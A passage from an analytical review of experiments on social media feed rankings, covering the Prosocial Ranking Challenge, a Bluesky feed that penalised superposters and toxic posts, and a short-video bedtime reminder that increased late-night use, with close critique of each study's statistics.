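Piccardi and colleagues reply that the model agreed with trained human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, and that they detected no difference in the effects between the parties. The agreement is reassuring about random errors, but not about a bias that the raters and the model share. The comparison between parties measures how readers reacted, not whether the model treated equivalent posts alike, and with 425 Republicans the study could have missed a moderate difference. Co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University that the team was concerned about censorship, so it deliberately didn't remove any posts. But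 to a post's author, a drop of 150 places may not be much different from removal.

A stricter definition of hostile posts might lose some of the benefit of hiding or moving them down. In an exploratory analysis, the three attitudes that best predicted colder feelings by the end of the experiment were dislike of the other party, rejection of facts, and opposition to cooperation. These are correlations, but they suggest that everyday partisan contempt, the hardest kind of hostility to define neutrally, may cause much of the harm.

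Both samples consisted of desktop users and leaned Democratic. The X study also included only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, about three-quarters of those screened, so its effects would probably be smaller across all users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people had not simply moved to their phones to find the missing posts, at least on Twitter, where participants also posted less from the mobile app.

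## Five alternative rankings tested on Facebook, Reddit and X

The browser-extension experiments described so far each tested one way of dealing with hostile posts, for six weeks at most. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique to compare five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. It reports results for 9,386 American desktop users between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included a presidential election. Most of the rankings were designed to show people more of something good, either instead of showing less of something bad or in addition to it.

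Three of the five rankings came from a contest. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, offered $60,000 in prizes for ranking algorithms worth testing in its call for entries, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024). The contest drew 21 entries, and its judges picked eight finalists. Stray's team added two rankings of its own, which use classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google.

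### What bridging means

Several of the rankings are based on bridging, which Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* defines as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. Bridging aims to make conflict more constructive without eliminating disagreement. Ovadya set out an early version for platforms in *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022).

The usual bridging method ranks a post highly if people who normally disagree respond well to it. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans would like post A, while 50% of each would like post B. If the parties are equally large, A gets more likes overall (55% against 50%), so a ranking based on likes puts it first. A bridging ranking might score each post by the lower of its two figures, which puts B first with 50% against A's 20%.

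Facebook has tested ranking comments by their appeal to diverse audiences, and X uses the same method to choose which user-written fact-checks to display. On Facebook, comments with this broad appeal were "much less likely" to be reported for bullying, hate or inciting violence, according to Thorburn and Ovadya's Nieman Lab article *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (2023).

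Bridging can also push politics out of a feed, because a recipe is more likely to appeal to both parties than an article about abortion. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple bridging formula could raise the quality of the websites among the top links, but it could also rank links on controversial topics lower. They suggest that a ranking may need to account for each post's topic.

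### How the five rankings work

The rankings applied to the first batch of posts in a feed. This was 50 posts on X and Reddit, and 10 posts followed by another 35 on Facebook. Advertisements and items without text stayed where they were.

The Uprank Bridging ranking reorders posts and comments without adding or removing any. Jigsaw's classifiers score each one for six qualities: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The average of the six scores determines the order. The researchers dropped a seventh classifier, for nuance, after finding it mostly detected long comments.

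Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic starts from the same average and subtracts two penalties:

**score = bridging − ½ × manipulative persuasion − ½ × toxicity**

The persuasion term covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined measure of moral outrage, scapegoating and alienation. The toxicity term covers general toxicity, insults, threats and identity attacks. In an invented example, a nurse posts about a bad shift and then rages at the politicians responsible. The post might score 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity. Uprank Bridging puts it above a mild thank-you note that scores 0.4 for bridging. With the penalties, the nurse's post falls to 0.15, below the note, which scores 0.05 on both negative terms and keeps 0.35.

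Neither formula includes the platform's prediction of what the user will like. On average, posts moved by about 30% of the length of the batch. A random shuffle would move them by about 33%, so very little of the platform's order can have survived, although the platform still chose the posts in the batch.

The contest entries change which posts people see. Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the batch, mainly with posts that contradict a political stereotype. Examples include posts about a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African-Americans, or Texas producing more solar energy than California. The language model GPT-4o selects these posts from a fixed list of accounts, pages and forums, and filters out outrage bait and strongly partisan posts.

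Diverse Approval replaces posts about political or social issues with other posts about such issues that both Democrats and Republicans are predicted to like. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" the average member of each party would find a post, rather than using votes from party members. A post needed an estimated score of at least 3 out of 5 for both parties. The researchers did not systematically check these estimates. Because the replacements are also political, the ranking does not remove politics from the feed, though it may still favour the least contentious issues.

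Add News inserts posts from 95 news outlets that two rating services consider reliable, without removing any other posts. The added posts match topics already in a person's feed and make up at most 15% of what that person sees in a day.

### A slightly smaller gap between the parties

Participants took surveys when they signed up, in the week before the election and before the inauguration in January. The researchers measured affective polarization with an index that combined people's warmth towards each party's voters with how comfortable they were having friends from each party. Averaged over the five rankings, this index fell by 0.027 SD relative to the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.05.

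The gap between the two parties on the 100-point warmth scale shrank by 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. That change, taken alone, is significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so the rankings offset roughly two and a half years of growth.

They also call the effect similar to the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found by moving hostile posts down on X, but that figure measured only warmth towards the other party. In the new experiment, about half of the fall in the index came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party, and neither half is statistically significant by itself. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties can narrow because they come to dislike everyone equally, which few would call an improvement. But trust in other people rose by 1.7 points, also on a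 100-point scale, which counts against that explanation.

Six of the ten outcomes the team had registered in advance did not detectably change: well-being, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, empathy with the other side, political knowledge and negative emotions. The data rule out an average gain in well-being of more than about 0.03 SD. Another study had found that hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD. The results here are somewhat reassuring because they rule out a fall in well-being of more than about 0.05 SD for the ranking that moved toxic posts down, though the two studies used different questionnaires.

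People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. Unlike the polarization result, this one would pass a strict correction for testing ten outcomes, which requires a P value below 0.005. The reported estimates imply P values of about 0.002 for experience and 0.02 for polarization.

The experience index combines four questions about the previous two weeks: whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. The first two measure benefit and the last two measure harm, so a lower score could mean that the feeds became less useful, that people saw more they considered harmful, or both.

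### Which ranking did best

In the table, negative numbers are good for polarization and bad for experience. An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
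| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |

Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had the best combination of results. It reduced polarization almost as much as Add News, and it was the only ranking with a significant rise in trust. It had no significant effect on experience, but the interval runs from about −0.05 to +0.02 SD, so it could have worsened experience as much as the average ranking did.

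The two Jigsaw rankings differ by only 0.027 SD, well within what chance could produce, and Stray acknowledged on the Ranking Challenge blog that the experiment was too small to tell them apart. It therefore can't establish that raising civil posts does little unless the ranking also lowers toxic ones. The Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*, an entry in a library of design ideas for platforms, leans toward that conclusion and describes the evidence for raising civil posts alone as a single null result. The conclusion is plausible, especially since Piccardi and colleagues reduced polarization just by moving hostile posts down.

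Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to the original idea of bridging, had the smallest effect on polarization. Add News had the largest effect, though it doesn't select for bridging at all. So the experiment supports the claim that some feed changes can reduce polarization, but it gives weaker support to the idea that bridging is the reason.

Add News also failed at its original purpose, which was to increase people's knowledge of current events. Participants were no better at telling true headlines from false ones, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 0.04 SD. People may have reported worse experiences because news is unpleasant to read.

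Stray and colleagues suggest that experiences may also have worsened because inserted posts from strangers displaced political posts that people valued. This could apply to Challenging Stereotypes, but not to Add News, which didn't remove any posts. Diverse Approval did replace political posts with posts from strangers, and its effect on experience was close to zero. Perhaps people mind being contradicted more than they mind seeing posts from strangers. The team also had little chance to test the rankings on users and improve them before the experiment, as a company would.

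### Did the rankings sacrifice engagement?

The paper's subtitle refers to reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". In its main figures, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20, while time on X rose by 0.32. These changes look tiny partly because they are averaged over all participants, including those who didn't use the platform. The table compares them with average use across the same group.

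| Platform | Average use (minutes a day) | Reported change | Change as a share of use | Simple average of the five rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5.6 | −0.37 | −7% | −0.29 (−5%) |
| Reddit | 1.8 | −0.20 | −11% | −0.12 (−7%) |
| X | 3.0 | +0.32 | +11% | +0.13 (+4%) |

The supplement also lists average use before the experiment: 11.2 minutes on Facebook, 4.8 on Reddit and 5.8 on X. Dividing the effects by these averages gives smaller changes of about −3%, −4% and +5%. But the averages cover fewer people, apparently only those with recorded use of each platform, so they are a poor match for effects averaged over everyone.

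The last column is there because the reported changes probably describe only two of the five rankings. Stray and colleagues present the changes as averages over all five, but the numbers match the supplement's estimates for the two Jigsaw rankings to within 0.001 minutes. The statistical method may explain this. It compares people on the same date who are the same number of days past their starting date. The control group took its starting date from the Jigsaw rankings, which began in early September. The other three rankings, the contest entries, began a month later, so their users would have no matching control users and would drop out of the calculation. Averaging the five separate estimates instead shrinks all three changes, the gain on X most.

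By either calculation, users spent less time on Facebook and Reddit. A 5% or 7% fall would be serious for Facebook, which watches visits so closely. The subtitle is easier to defend for the three platforms together. The advance registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), listed total time across all three as a main outcome. The paper reports that this total fell by 0.19 minutes, or about 2%, with an interval from a 5% loss to almost no change. But no company owns all three platforms, so extra time on X would not make up for Facebook's loss.

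### Was X below the trade-off curve?

Time spent on X seems to have risen under the alternative rankings while users became less polarized. Stray and colleagues, who treat time spent as a measure of what is good for business, infer that not every platform is on the trade-off curve, where reducing harm always means losing some usefulness. Stray wrote that the team doesn't know why X differed from the other two platforms. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford guesses that X's own ranking may have become so infuriating that people found the alternatives a relief and stayed longer.

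That fits the earlier finding that X's ranked feed shows people angrier political posts than they say they want. It does not fit well with the result for Diverse Approval, which replaced the political posts on X with milder ones, and time spent on X fell by about 17%.

The time may also have come from the other platforms. The extension changed all three feeds at once, so someone who found Facebook duller could have opened X instead. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X before the experiment, the drop in Facebook time almost disappeared. This is consistent with Facebook losing time to X, though it could also be chance. If people did switch, X might gain much less by changing its ranking while its rivals kept theirs.

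Initial differences between the groups could also have produced part of the pattern. Before the new rankings began, treated Facebook users spent 1.1 minutes a day more on the platform than the control group, and treated X users spent 0.9 minutes a day less than theirs. Neither difference is statistically significant, but both are larger than the effects the study reports. Unusually high use tends to fall over time and unusually low use tends to rise, which would look like a loss on Facebook and a gain on X even if the rankings had no effect. The same tendency would predict a small gain on Reddit, but the study found a loss there.

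The estimates of time spent are probably less certain than the small reported standard errors suggest. The researchers' method gains precision from the large number of days, but they randomized people, not days, and a few heavy users can shift a group's average for months. If the change in people's average daily use of X had a standard deviation of 10 minutes, a comparison of two groups of 2,700 people would have a standard error of about 0.27 minutes. That is more than three times the reported one, and a gain of 0.32 minutes could easily be due to chance.

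The inference about the curve may still be right. X has since said that its July 2026 change sharply reduced ragebait, and X presumably would not have kept the change if many people had left. But this experiment is only suggestive evidence for the inference. It also measured each person's polarization once for all three platforms, so it can't show that the new order on X caused the reduction in polarization.

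### Who stayed until the end

The researchers screened more than 250,000 people to find their sample. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 (22%) answered the final survey. The registration had allowed for up to 12,000 people at the end. The polarization result is based on the about 5,000 people in the main sample who answered at least one of the two later surveys.

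People dropped out at about the same rate whichever feed they had, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. It is less clear whether the results apply to other people. Someone who keeps a research extension installed for months, for two $5 payments and a chance at $500, may be unusually tolerant of an altered feed. The sample also leaned Democratic (62%), and everyone in it did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer.

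Stray and colleagues expect that the six-month experiment lasted long enough for people to adjust, but many of the survey answers came from people who had only recently started using the new rankings. The contest entries reached X and Reddit in early October and Facebook only on 21 October, eight days before the pre-election survey opened. The published estimate combines that survey with the January one, and more than half of the combined answers came from before the election.

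Jigsaw partly funded the two rankings built on its classifiers, and some of its staff are among the paper's authors, although the paper declares no competing interests. The team registered its plans in advance, and one of the two Jigsaw rankings had no significant effect on polarization, so there's no particular reason to distrust the results. An independent repeat would still be valuable. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective, the service that supplies the classifiers, will close on 31 December 2026, so anyone repeating those two rankings after that will have to build a substitute.

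### If a platform did this for everyone

An effect of 0.027 SD is small even for a ranking change. Stray and colleagues expect it would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking itself, for three reasons.

The extension didn't change feeds on phones. Participants' recorded use of the three sites averaged less than nine minutes a day, but half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, so for many of them the extension changed only a small part of what they saw.

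They also expect effects to spread between users, because people who are less polarized tend to like and share less polarizing posts. Politicians, journalists and other creators might write differently if constructive posts reached more people. Clementson similarly argues that rankings shape the supply of misinformation.

Nobody has tested any of this for these rankings. The argument about phones is the strongest, because it requires only that people react to the same posts on a phone roughly as they do on a computer. But the drawbacks, including the worse experiences and the time lost on Facebook, would presumably grow along with the benefits.

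Creators' responses to a new ranking could help or hurt. Facebook's 2018 change shows that publishers and political parties adapt to what a ranking measures, even when that differs from what its designers wanted. A sixth of the Uprank Bridging score depends on whether a post contains a personal story, so a campaign could add one to its usual attack and gain up to 0.17 points without becoming any more constructive. Subtracting points for scapegoating and insults would help only as long as the classifiers recognised them.

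Stray has since helped to build MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that scores posts for how constructive they are as well as for predicted engagement. Angry posts and strong disagreement can count as constructive, according to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). MySky had more than 60,000 daily users by September, DiResta and Kramer (2026) report in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. That is more than six times the size of the experiment, but these people chose the feed and can adjust its settings, so the user count isn't evidence of how the same ranking would affect people who didn't choose it.

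## Bluesky: a feed that limits the reach of extreme accounts

MySky exists because Bluesky lets anyone write a feed and offer it to users. This lets outside researchers choose which posts a feed shows, whereas on Facebook or X they can usually only rearrange or hide posts that the company's algorithm has already chosen.

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that took advantage of this. The researchers recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. *Nature* accepted the hypotheses and methods before the experiment began. Of the 1,834 people who opened their assigned feed, 1,475 stayed active enough to be included in the results.

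### Three feeds built from scratch

Bluesky publishes every public post, like and comment in real time. The team collected about 20 million posts from this stream, removed spam, pornography, hate speech and anything not in English, and used classifiers to label the rest. Their own system then ranked the posts for each participant, so they controlled every step from selecting the posts to displaying them.

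The engagement-based feed took the posts with the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week, then picked those most similar to posts the participant had engaged with before. Unlike most chronological feeds, the one in this experiment apparently wasn't limited to followed accounts, because the supplement describes its posts as a sample from the whole platform. The chronological feed's mix of content was close to Bluesky's overall mix, so comparing the two feeds shows how much engagement ranking changes that mix.

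The researchers called the third feed "diversified extremity". It started from the engagement-based ranking and adjusted only political posts, in this order of priority:

- It lowered posts from "superposters", defined as accounts that had posted more than five times in 24 hours (roughly the most active 1%).
- It lowered posts that Perspective, Google's classifier, rated as likely to be toxic.
- It raised posts that Perspective rated as constructive, meaning specific or well reasoned and not disrespectful.

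### Did the new feed filter content?

The feed did filter content, though public accounts of the study differ on this. The paper's supplement includes all three adjustments in the scoring formula, and Northwestern University's press release, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, lists them. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the business school where William Brady works, says the new algorithm "merely turned down the volume" on accounts that engagement ranking amplifies. It quotes Brady as saying that the team wasn't making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself".

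No group of participants had a feed with only the superposter penalty, so the results support the combination of adjustments and not any one of them. The experiment can't show that limiting a few prolific accounts is enough to make a feed less toxic. Some of the drop in toxicity was almost automatic, because the formula also penalized toxic posts directly.

A pilot suggests that the content terms alone could have had an effect. Its formula had terms for toxicity and constructiveness but none for superposters, and it favoured constructive posts only slightly. A wholly toxic post with 1,000 likes scored about the same as a wholly constructive one with 690. Even so, 2.8% of the top 250 posts were toxic, compared with 4.3% under engagement ranking. This is weak evidence because the difference is only about four posts.

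The feed also never measured how extreme an account was. Brady and colleagues assumed that people with extreme views post more often and more abusively, so penalizing both habits should reduce their influence. That assumption may be true on average, but the rule penalizes a moderate reporter who posts ten times on election night and doesn't affect an extremist who posts twice a day in polite language.

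*Nature* published the reviewers' related objections with Brady's replies. Two reviewers doubted that the feed, originally called "representative diversification", was representative of anything in particular, so the team renamed it. One reviewer also thought that an algorithm built to reduce toxicity would almost automatically reduce moral and emotional posts. Brady replied that a post can be moral and emotional without being toxic, such as a call to collective action or a shamefaced apology. This is a fair defence of the result for moral outrage, which the formula didn't penalize, but not of the result for toxicity.

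The new feed contained slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement-based one, even though one of its adjustments promoted them. The supplement gives two explanations. First, about 10% of the posts that the classifier rated constructive also expressed moral outrage, which engagement ranking amplifies. Second, superposters' posts were both more constructive and more toxic on average than other people's, so penalizing these accounts removed some of the posts that the formula was meant to promote. A company that adds several terms to a ranking score needs to check the resulting feed, because the terms can offset one another.

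### What people saw

After the election, people with the engagement-based feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological feed. They also saw 79.2% more moral outrage and, across the periods before and after the election, 13% to 17% more toxic posts, according to a summary of the paper on Giglietto's website. Northwestern University reports that before the election, they saw roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content. It also reports that both were nearly 80% higher after the election, but that figure is correct only for moral outrage.

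Measured in numbers of posts, engagement ranking made the feed much more political but only a little more toxic. Kellogg Insight reports that nearly a quarter of Bluesky posts were political and 6% were toxic over the study period. If the chronological feed matched those averages, a 57.3% rise would take political posts from about 24 in every hundred to 38, and a 17% rise would take toxic posts from six to seven.

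The new feed had less moral outrage, toxicity and politics than the engagement-based one, both before and after the election. Posts about group identity, morality or emotion, counted together, made up almost 16% of Bluesky. Engagement ranking raised their share by 5.1% before the election and 23.1% after it, and the new feed cut the share by 6% to 7% relative to engagement ranking. After the election, the new feed would have about 18 of these posts in every hundred, compared with nearly 20 in the engagement-based feed and 16 in the chronological one, so it reversed only part of the increase from engagement ranking.

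The election may not be the only reason the effects were larger afterwards. Activity on Bluesky grew more than tenfold between August and December 2024, partly because people were leaving X. In a sample of about 2,900 accounts, those that had joined since September expressed more moral outrage than older ones, though they were no more toxic.

### Beliefs about other people

The researchers were mainly interested in social norms. They thought a feed full of hostility would lead people to overestimate how common and acceptable hostility is. In weekly surveys, they asked participants what share of Bluesky's content was toxic and political, and how acceptable other users would find posting such content.

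People overestimated the amount of toxic content, by about 33 percentage points in the chronological group before the election. The engagement-based group saw more toxic posts, but its estimate was 3.75 points lower. The team had predicted the opposite. The lower estimate was slightly more accurate, although the supplement describes a similar shift on a combined measure as a loss of accuracy.

The result for acceptability also went the wrong way. On a 100-point scale, people with the engagement-based feed rated others' acceptance of toxic posts lower than people with the chronological feed did, by 5.2 points before the election and 4.8 after it. Brady told Kellogg Insight that this may be because toxic posts often come with angry replies, which make the community look intolerant of them. (A quotation from Brady in the press release reverses the direction.) In one version of the analysis,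 the chronological group overestimated acceptance by about 2 points and the engagement-based group underestimated it by about 3, so the size of the error hardly differed between them.

Before the election, people with the new feed thought others were more accepting of toxic posts than people with the engagement-based feed did, by 3.4 points. The researchers count this as an improvement in accuracy. But participants with the new feed also said they found posting toxic content more acceptable themselves, by about 4 points, which isn't clearly progress if the aim is to reduce abuse.

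The 3.4-point result is also fragile. Its P value is 0.027, which would no longer be significant after correcting for even two tests, and the study ran many. The team had decided not to correct its main tests because it had predicted their direction in advance. A reviewer objected that predicting a direction doesn't solve the problem. Brady answered that the team was looking for consistent patterns across outcomes, and added a correction for the exploratory tests only. The researchers also filled in missing survey answers with the average for that person's feed, as planned. This makes answers look more uniform than they are and can make weak effects appear significant.

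As predicted, people with the engagement-based feed thought after the election that Democrats and Republicans disliked each other more, by about 3.5 to 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. The new feed reduced hostile content but had no significant effect on this perception.

The feeds had no detectable effect on participants' own positions on six political issues, such as abortion and gun control. The team had planned to make participants' own hostility to the other party a main outcome, but demoted it after reviewers warned that the sample was too small. One reviewer cited an earlier experiment with more than 17,000 people that found effects of only 0.03 to 0.06 SD, while the Bluesky experiment was designed to detect effects of 0.20 SD.

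### Enjoyment and use

After the election, people with the new feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed. On a separate question, they rated the posts in their feed as slightly less enjoyable, according to the summary on Giglietto's website. The new feed's effect on usefulness may therefore be mixed, though better than a company might fear.

The study offers only limited evidence for Brady's claim to Kellogg Insight that the new algorithm did "not lose people because they were bored". About 17% of people with the new feed dropped out, compared with 20% of those with the engagement-based one, and the dropout rates for the three feeds didn't differ significantly. The number of logins didn't differ significantly either, but participants were required to log in twice a day. Before the election, the data are compatible with between about 2.3 fewer and 2.7 more logins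 a week with the new feed (17% and 19% of the required 14). A reviewer also asked about time spent and content viewed, but the reply covered only logins.

The feeds didn't clearly change which kinds of posts people liked, shared or wrote either. For most kinds of content, though, the data could rule out only falls of more than roughly 50% to 70% and rises of more than 100% to 175%. The new feed could have cut people's engagement with moral or emotional posts by a third without the study detecting it.

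### A few people's clicks

Only 13.6% of participants, about 200 people, ever engaged with a toxic post. The most active 5%, about 74 people, accounted for 75% of engagement with toxic posts.

Chance can't explain this much concentration, though some is inevitable when toxic posts are rare. Participants had to interact with posts at least three times a week, or 24 times over the study. If they had chosen posts without regard to toxicity and 6% were toxic, about 77% of participants would have engaged with at least one toxic post. Most people apparently passed over toxic posts or disliked them.

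A small group can determine what everyone else sees if a feed ranks posts by total engagement. Imagine a platform with 1,000 users, where 50 like every toxic post and the other 950 never like one, while everyone likes one in 50 ordinary posts. A toxic post gets 50 likes and an ordinary post averages 20, so the feed promotes the toxic post to all 1,000 users, including the 950 who never like such posts.

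The study has some evidence that popularity works this way. Brady and colleagues compared posts from accounts that participants followed with posts by strangers, which reached the feed because they were popular across Bluesky. Strangers' posts were more toxic throughout the study. At its peak, the toxic share was 15.8% for strangers' posts and 10.0% for posts from followed accounts. The researchers didn't trace whose likes had lifted each post, so the influence of a small group is an inference.

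The supplement describes the new feed as evenly split between posts from followed accounts and posts from strangers, but it doesn't describe such a split for the engagement-based feed. If the engagement-based feed showed more posts from strangers, that could explain part of its higher toxicity. It can't explain all of it, because the new feed was less toxic in both groups of posts.

This concentration is the best reason to think that a provider could reduce exposure to toxic posts without losing much engagement. If 86% of people never engage with toxic posts in eight weeks, showing them fewer would lose the provider almost none of their clicks, and any lost engagement would come mainly from a small minority. The provider could also limit how much each person's likes count towards a post's popularity, which would address the problem more directly than a penalty on people who post often. The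 experiment didn't test such a limit.

One reason for caution is that people can read a post with interest without interacting with it, so a post that gets no clicks may still have value. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts in their follow-up experiment, participants became lonelier. Another reason is that the minority may matter a great deal to the business. If the 5% who engage most with toxic posts accounted for 15% of all time spent and cut their use by a tenth, total time would fall by 1.5%, which a company like Facebook might well refuse to accept.

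The benefit to everyone else also depends on how personalized the feed already is. Kalra found that personalization on TipTop already steered toxic posts away from people who didn't want them, so a similar change there would help those people less.

### Would it work on a larger platform?

One reviewer worried mainly about how far the results would apply elsewhere. The team first planned to recruit people who had never used Bluesky and give them anonymous accounts, but a reviewer objected that they would have no friends there and no reputation to protect. The team switched to existing users, which satisfied the reviewer. But Bluesky is still a small platform with a left-leaning membership, so many political arguments there are probably between people on the same side. The weeks around a presidential election were also an unusual time to study them.

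The engagement-based feed is a bigger limitation. Brady told a reviewer that it was designed mainly to maximize engagement, with Twitter's published code as a reference. The feed selected posts by popularity and similarity, while Facebook's ranking also penalizes posts the company considers problematic. The new feed may therefore have a smaller advantage over a commercial feed that already has such penalties than over this simple one.

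Feeds that rank by predicted engagement can have opposite effects on political content. In Meta's 2020 experiment, Facebook's ranked feed had less political content than the chronological one, whereas engagement ranking on Bluesky increased political content by more than half.

The findings about exposure are the most likely to carry over, at least in direction. Milli and colleagues, who studied Twitter's own algorithm, also found more anger in its ranked feed than in its chronological one. The findings about enjoyment and use are less certain because participants were paid and had a login quota, so their behavior doesn't show whether ordinary users would stay. A commercial platform could test this by giving the new ranking to a random group of users with no quota and checking separately whether the people who engage most with toxic posts leave.

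## Reminders, screen-time tools and user controls

The rankings tested on Bluesky and in the browser experiments changed people's feeds without requiring them to do anything. Platforms can also keep the ranking's goal the same and ask users to act, by going to bed, setting a time limit or pressing "not interested". These measures cost little and let people who like their feed keep it as it is. Whether they work depends on how people respond and what the ranking system learns from those responses.

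### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, tried to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers, as if talking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep. The platform promoted these clips to a random 10% of its users from 29 April to 6 May, and *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the results.

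Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to the ranking score of every reminder clip for these users. The bonus stopped once a reminder had appeared, so each person got at most one extra clip in a feed of about 400 videos a day. Everyone else kept the ordinary ranking. The researchers compared 100,000 people from each group.

| Outcome | Change in the campaign week | Change afterwards |
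|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% through week 8 |
| Total time on the app | +2.18% | +0.8% to +1.0% through week 6, then not detectable |
| Time playing short videos | +2.71% | smaller gains that also lasted for weeks |
| Time watching live streams | not detectable | not detectable |

A typical user spends about 1.8 hours a day on the app, so the rise in total time is roughly 2.4 minutes a day. This is an average over everyone in the promoted group, although only 18.5% of them had a reminder in their feed, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

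Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among the people the bonus reached. This percentage is probably too high because it compares the increase with average late-night use across all users, including the roughly one-third who never opened the app at night that week. Compared with the average among users who did, the increase is about 60%.

The researchers calculated their standard errors as if each person's eight days were independent, but even if those days were identical, the rises in late-night and total use would be far larger than chance would explain. A company that judged the campaign by how many people saw a reminder would have called it a success even though use rose.

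### What the feed may have learned

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to the recommender system. They propose this sequence:

1. The system underestimates how much some users like celebrity videos, so it rarely shows them any.
2. Because these users rarely see such videos, they produce little behaviour that could correct the estimate.
3. The bonus puts a celebrity's reminder into the feed, and the user watches it.
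4. The system takes this as evidence of interest and starts recommending more celebrity videos and related entertainment.
5. The bonus ends, but the system keeps its new estimate, so the feed stays more engaging than before.

Suppose the system shows a type of video only if it estimates at least a 20% chance that the user will watch. For celebrity videos it estimates 15%, but the true figure is 40%. Without the campaign, the estimate would stay at 15%, because the system would never show the user a celebrity video. One reminder watched to the end might raise it to 22%. The system would then start showing celebrity videos, and its estimate would move towards 40% without further reminders.

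### Relearning, novelty or persuasion?

Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later, and the mix of videos in people's feeds had changed. Novelty doesn't explain this well, because the extra viewing should then have been mostly of the reminders and ended with them. Nor does the idea that the celebrities somehow persuaded people that late-night videos were worth staying up for, because that effect should have faded with the message.

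Over those eight weeks, games' share of recommendations rose about 3.9% and anime's rose 2.5%, while cars, books and current affairs lost share. The categories that gained most tended to be those already common in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos. We would expect this pattern if the system had updated its picture of each user, but not if the cause were novelty or persuasion.

The results don't clearly support another possible explanation, that the reminders worked like advertisements for celebrity entertainment. If they had, people should have become more likely to watch celebrity-related videos when the feed offered them. Instead, people became more likely to watch offered videos in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content (p = 0.23). Luo and colleagues think the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. People probably hadn't just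 grown fonder of the app, because they didn't spend more time on live streams, which the short-video ranking doesn't select.

Another of the tests provides only weak evidence for the theory, which predicts the largest change among people who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system had the most left to learn about them. The estimated rise in the celebrity share was largest in the two middle groups, at 1.1% and 1.7%, and was 0.6% or less in the others. But none of the differences between groups is statistically significant.

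Celebrity videos' share of recommendations also barely rose, from 2.03% to about 2.04% in the eight weeks after the campaign. So if relearning explains the extra use, most of the increase must have come from better choices within categories or from related entertainment.

The late nights could themselves have changed the mix. People may watch more games and anime at 2 a.m. than at noon, and the platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, so anything that kept people up could shift their average feed toward games and anime. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help separate these explanations. The evidence that the campaign backfired is much stronger than the evidence about why, although relearning fits the results better than novelty or persuasion does.

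The experiment didn't measure sleep or satisfaction. People may have enjoyed a better-matched feed, but the platform ran the campaign because it considered those late hours unhealthy. If relearning was the cause, the platform could show reminders outside the feed or exclude people's responses to them from the data used to train its ranking, though the experiment didn't test either option.

### TikTok's screen-time tools

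The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates and take effective measures against them. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under this law on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online. Two years later, it preliminarily found that the app's addictive design breaks the law, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

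The Commission found that TikTok's screen-time tools don't seem to help people control their use, because they are easy to dismiss and add little friction. Parental controls may fail because parents need time and skill to set them up. TikTok had also disregarded signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

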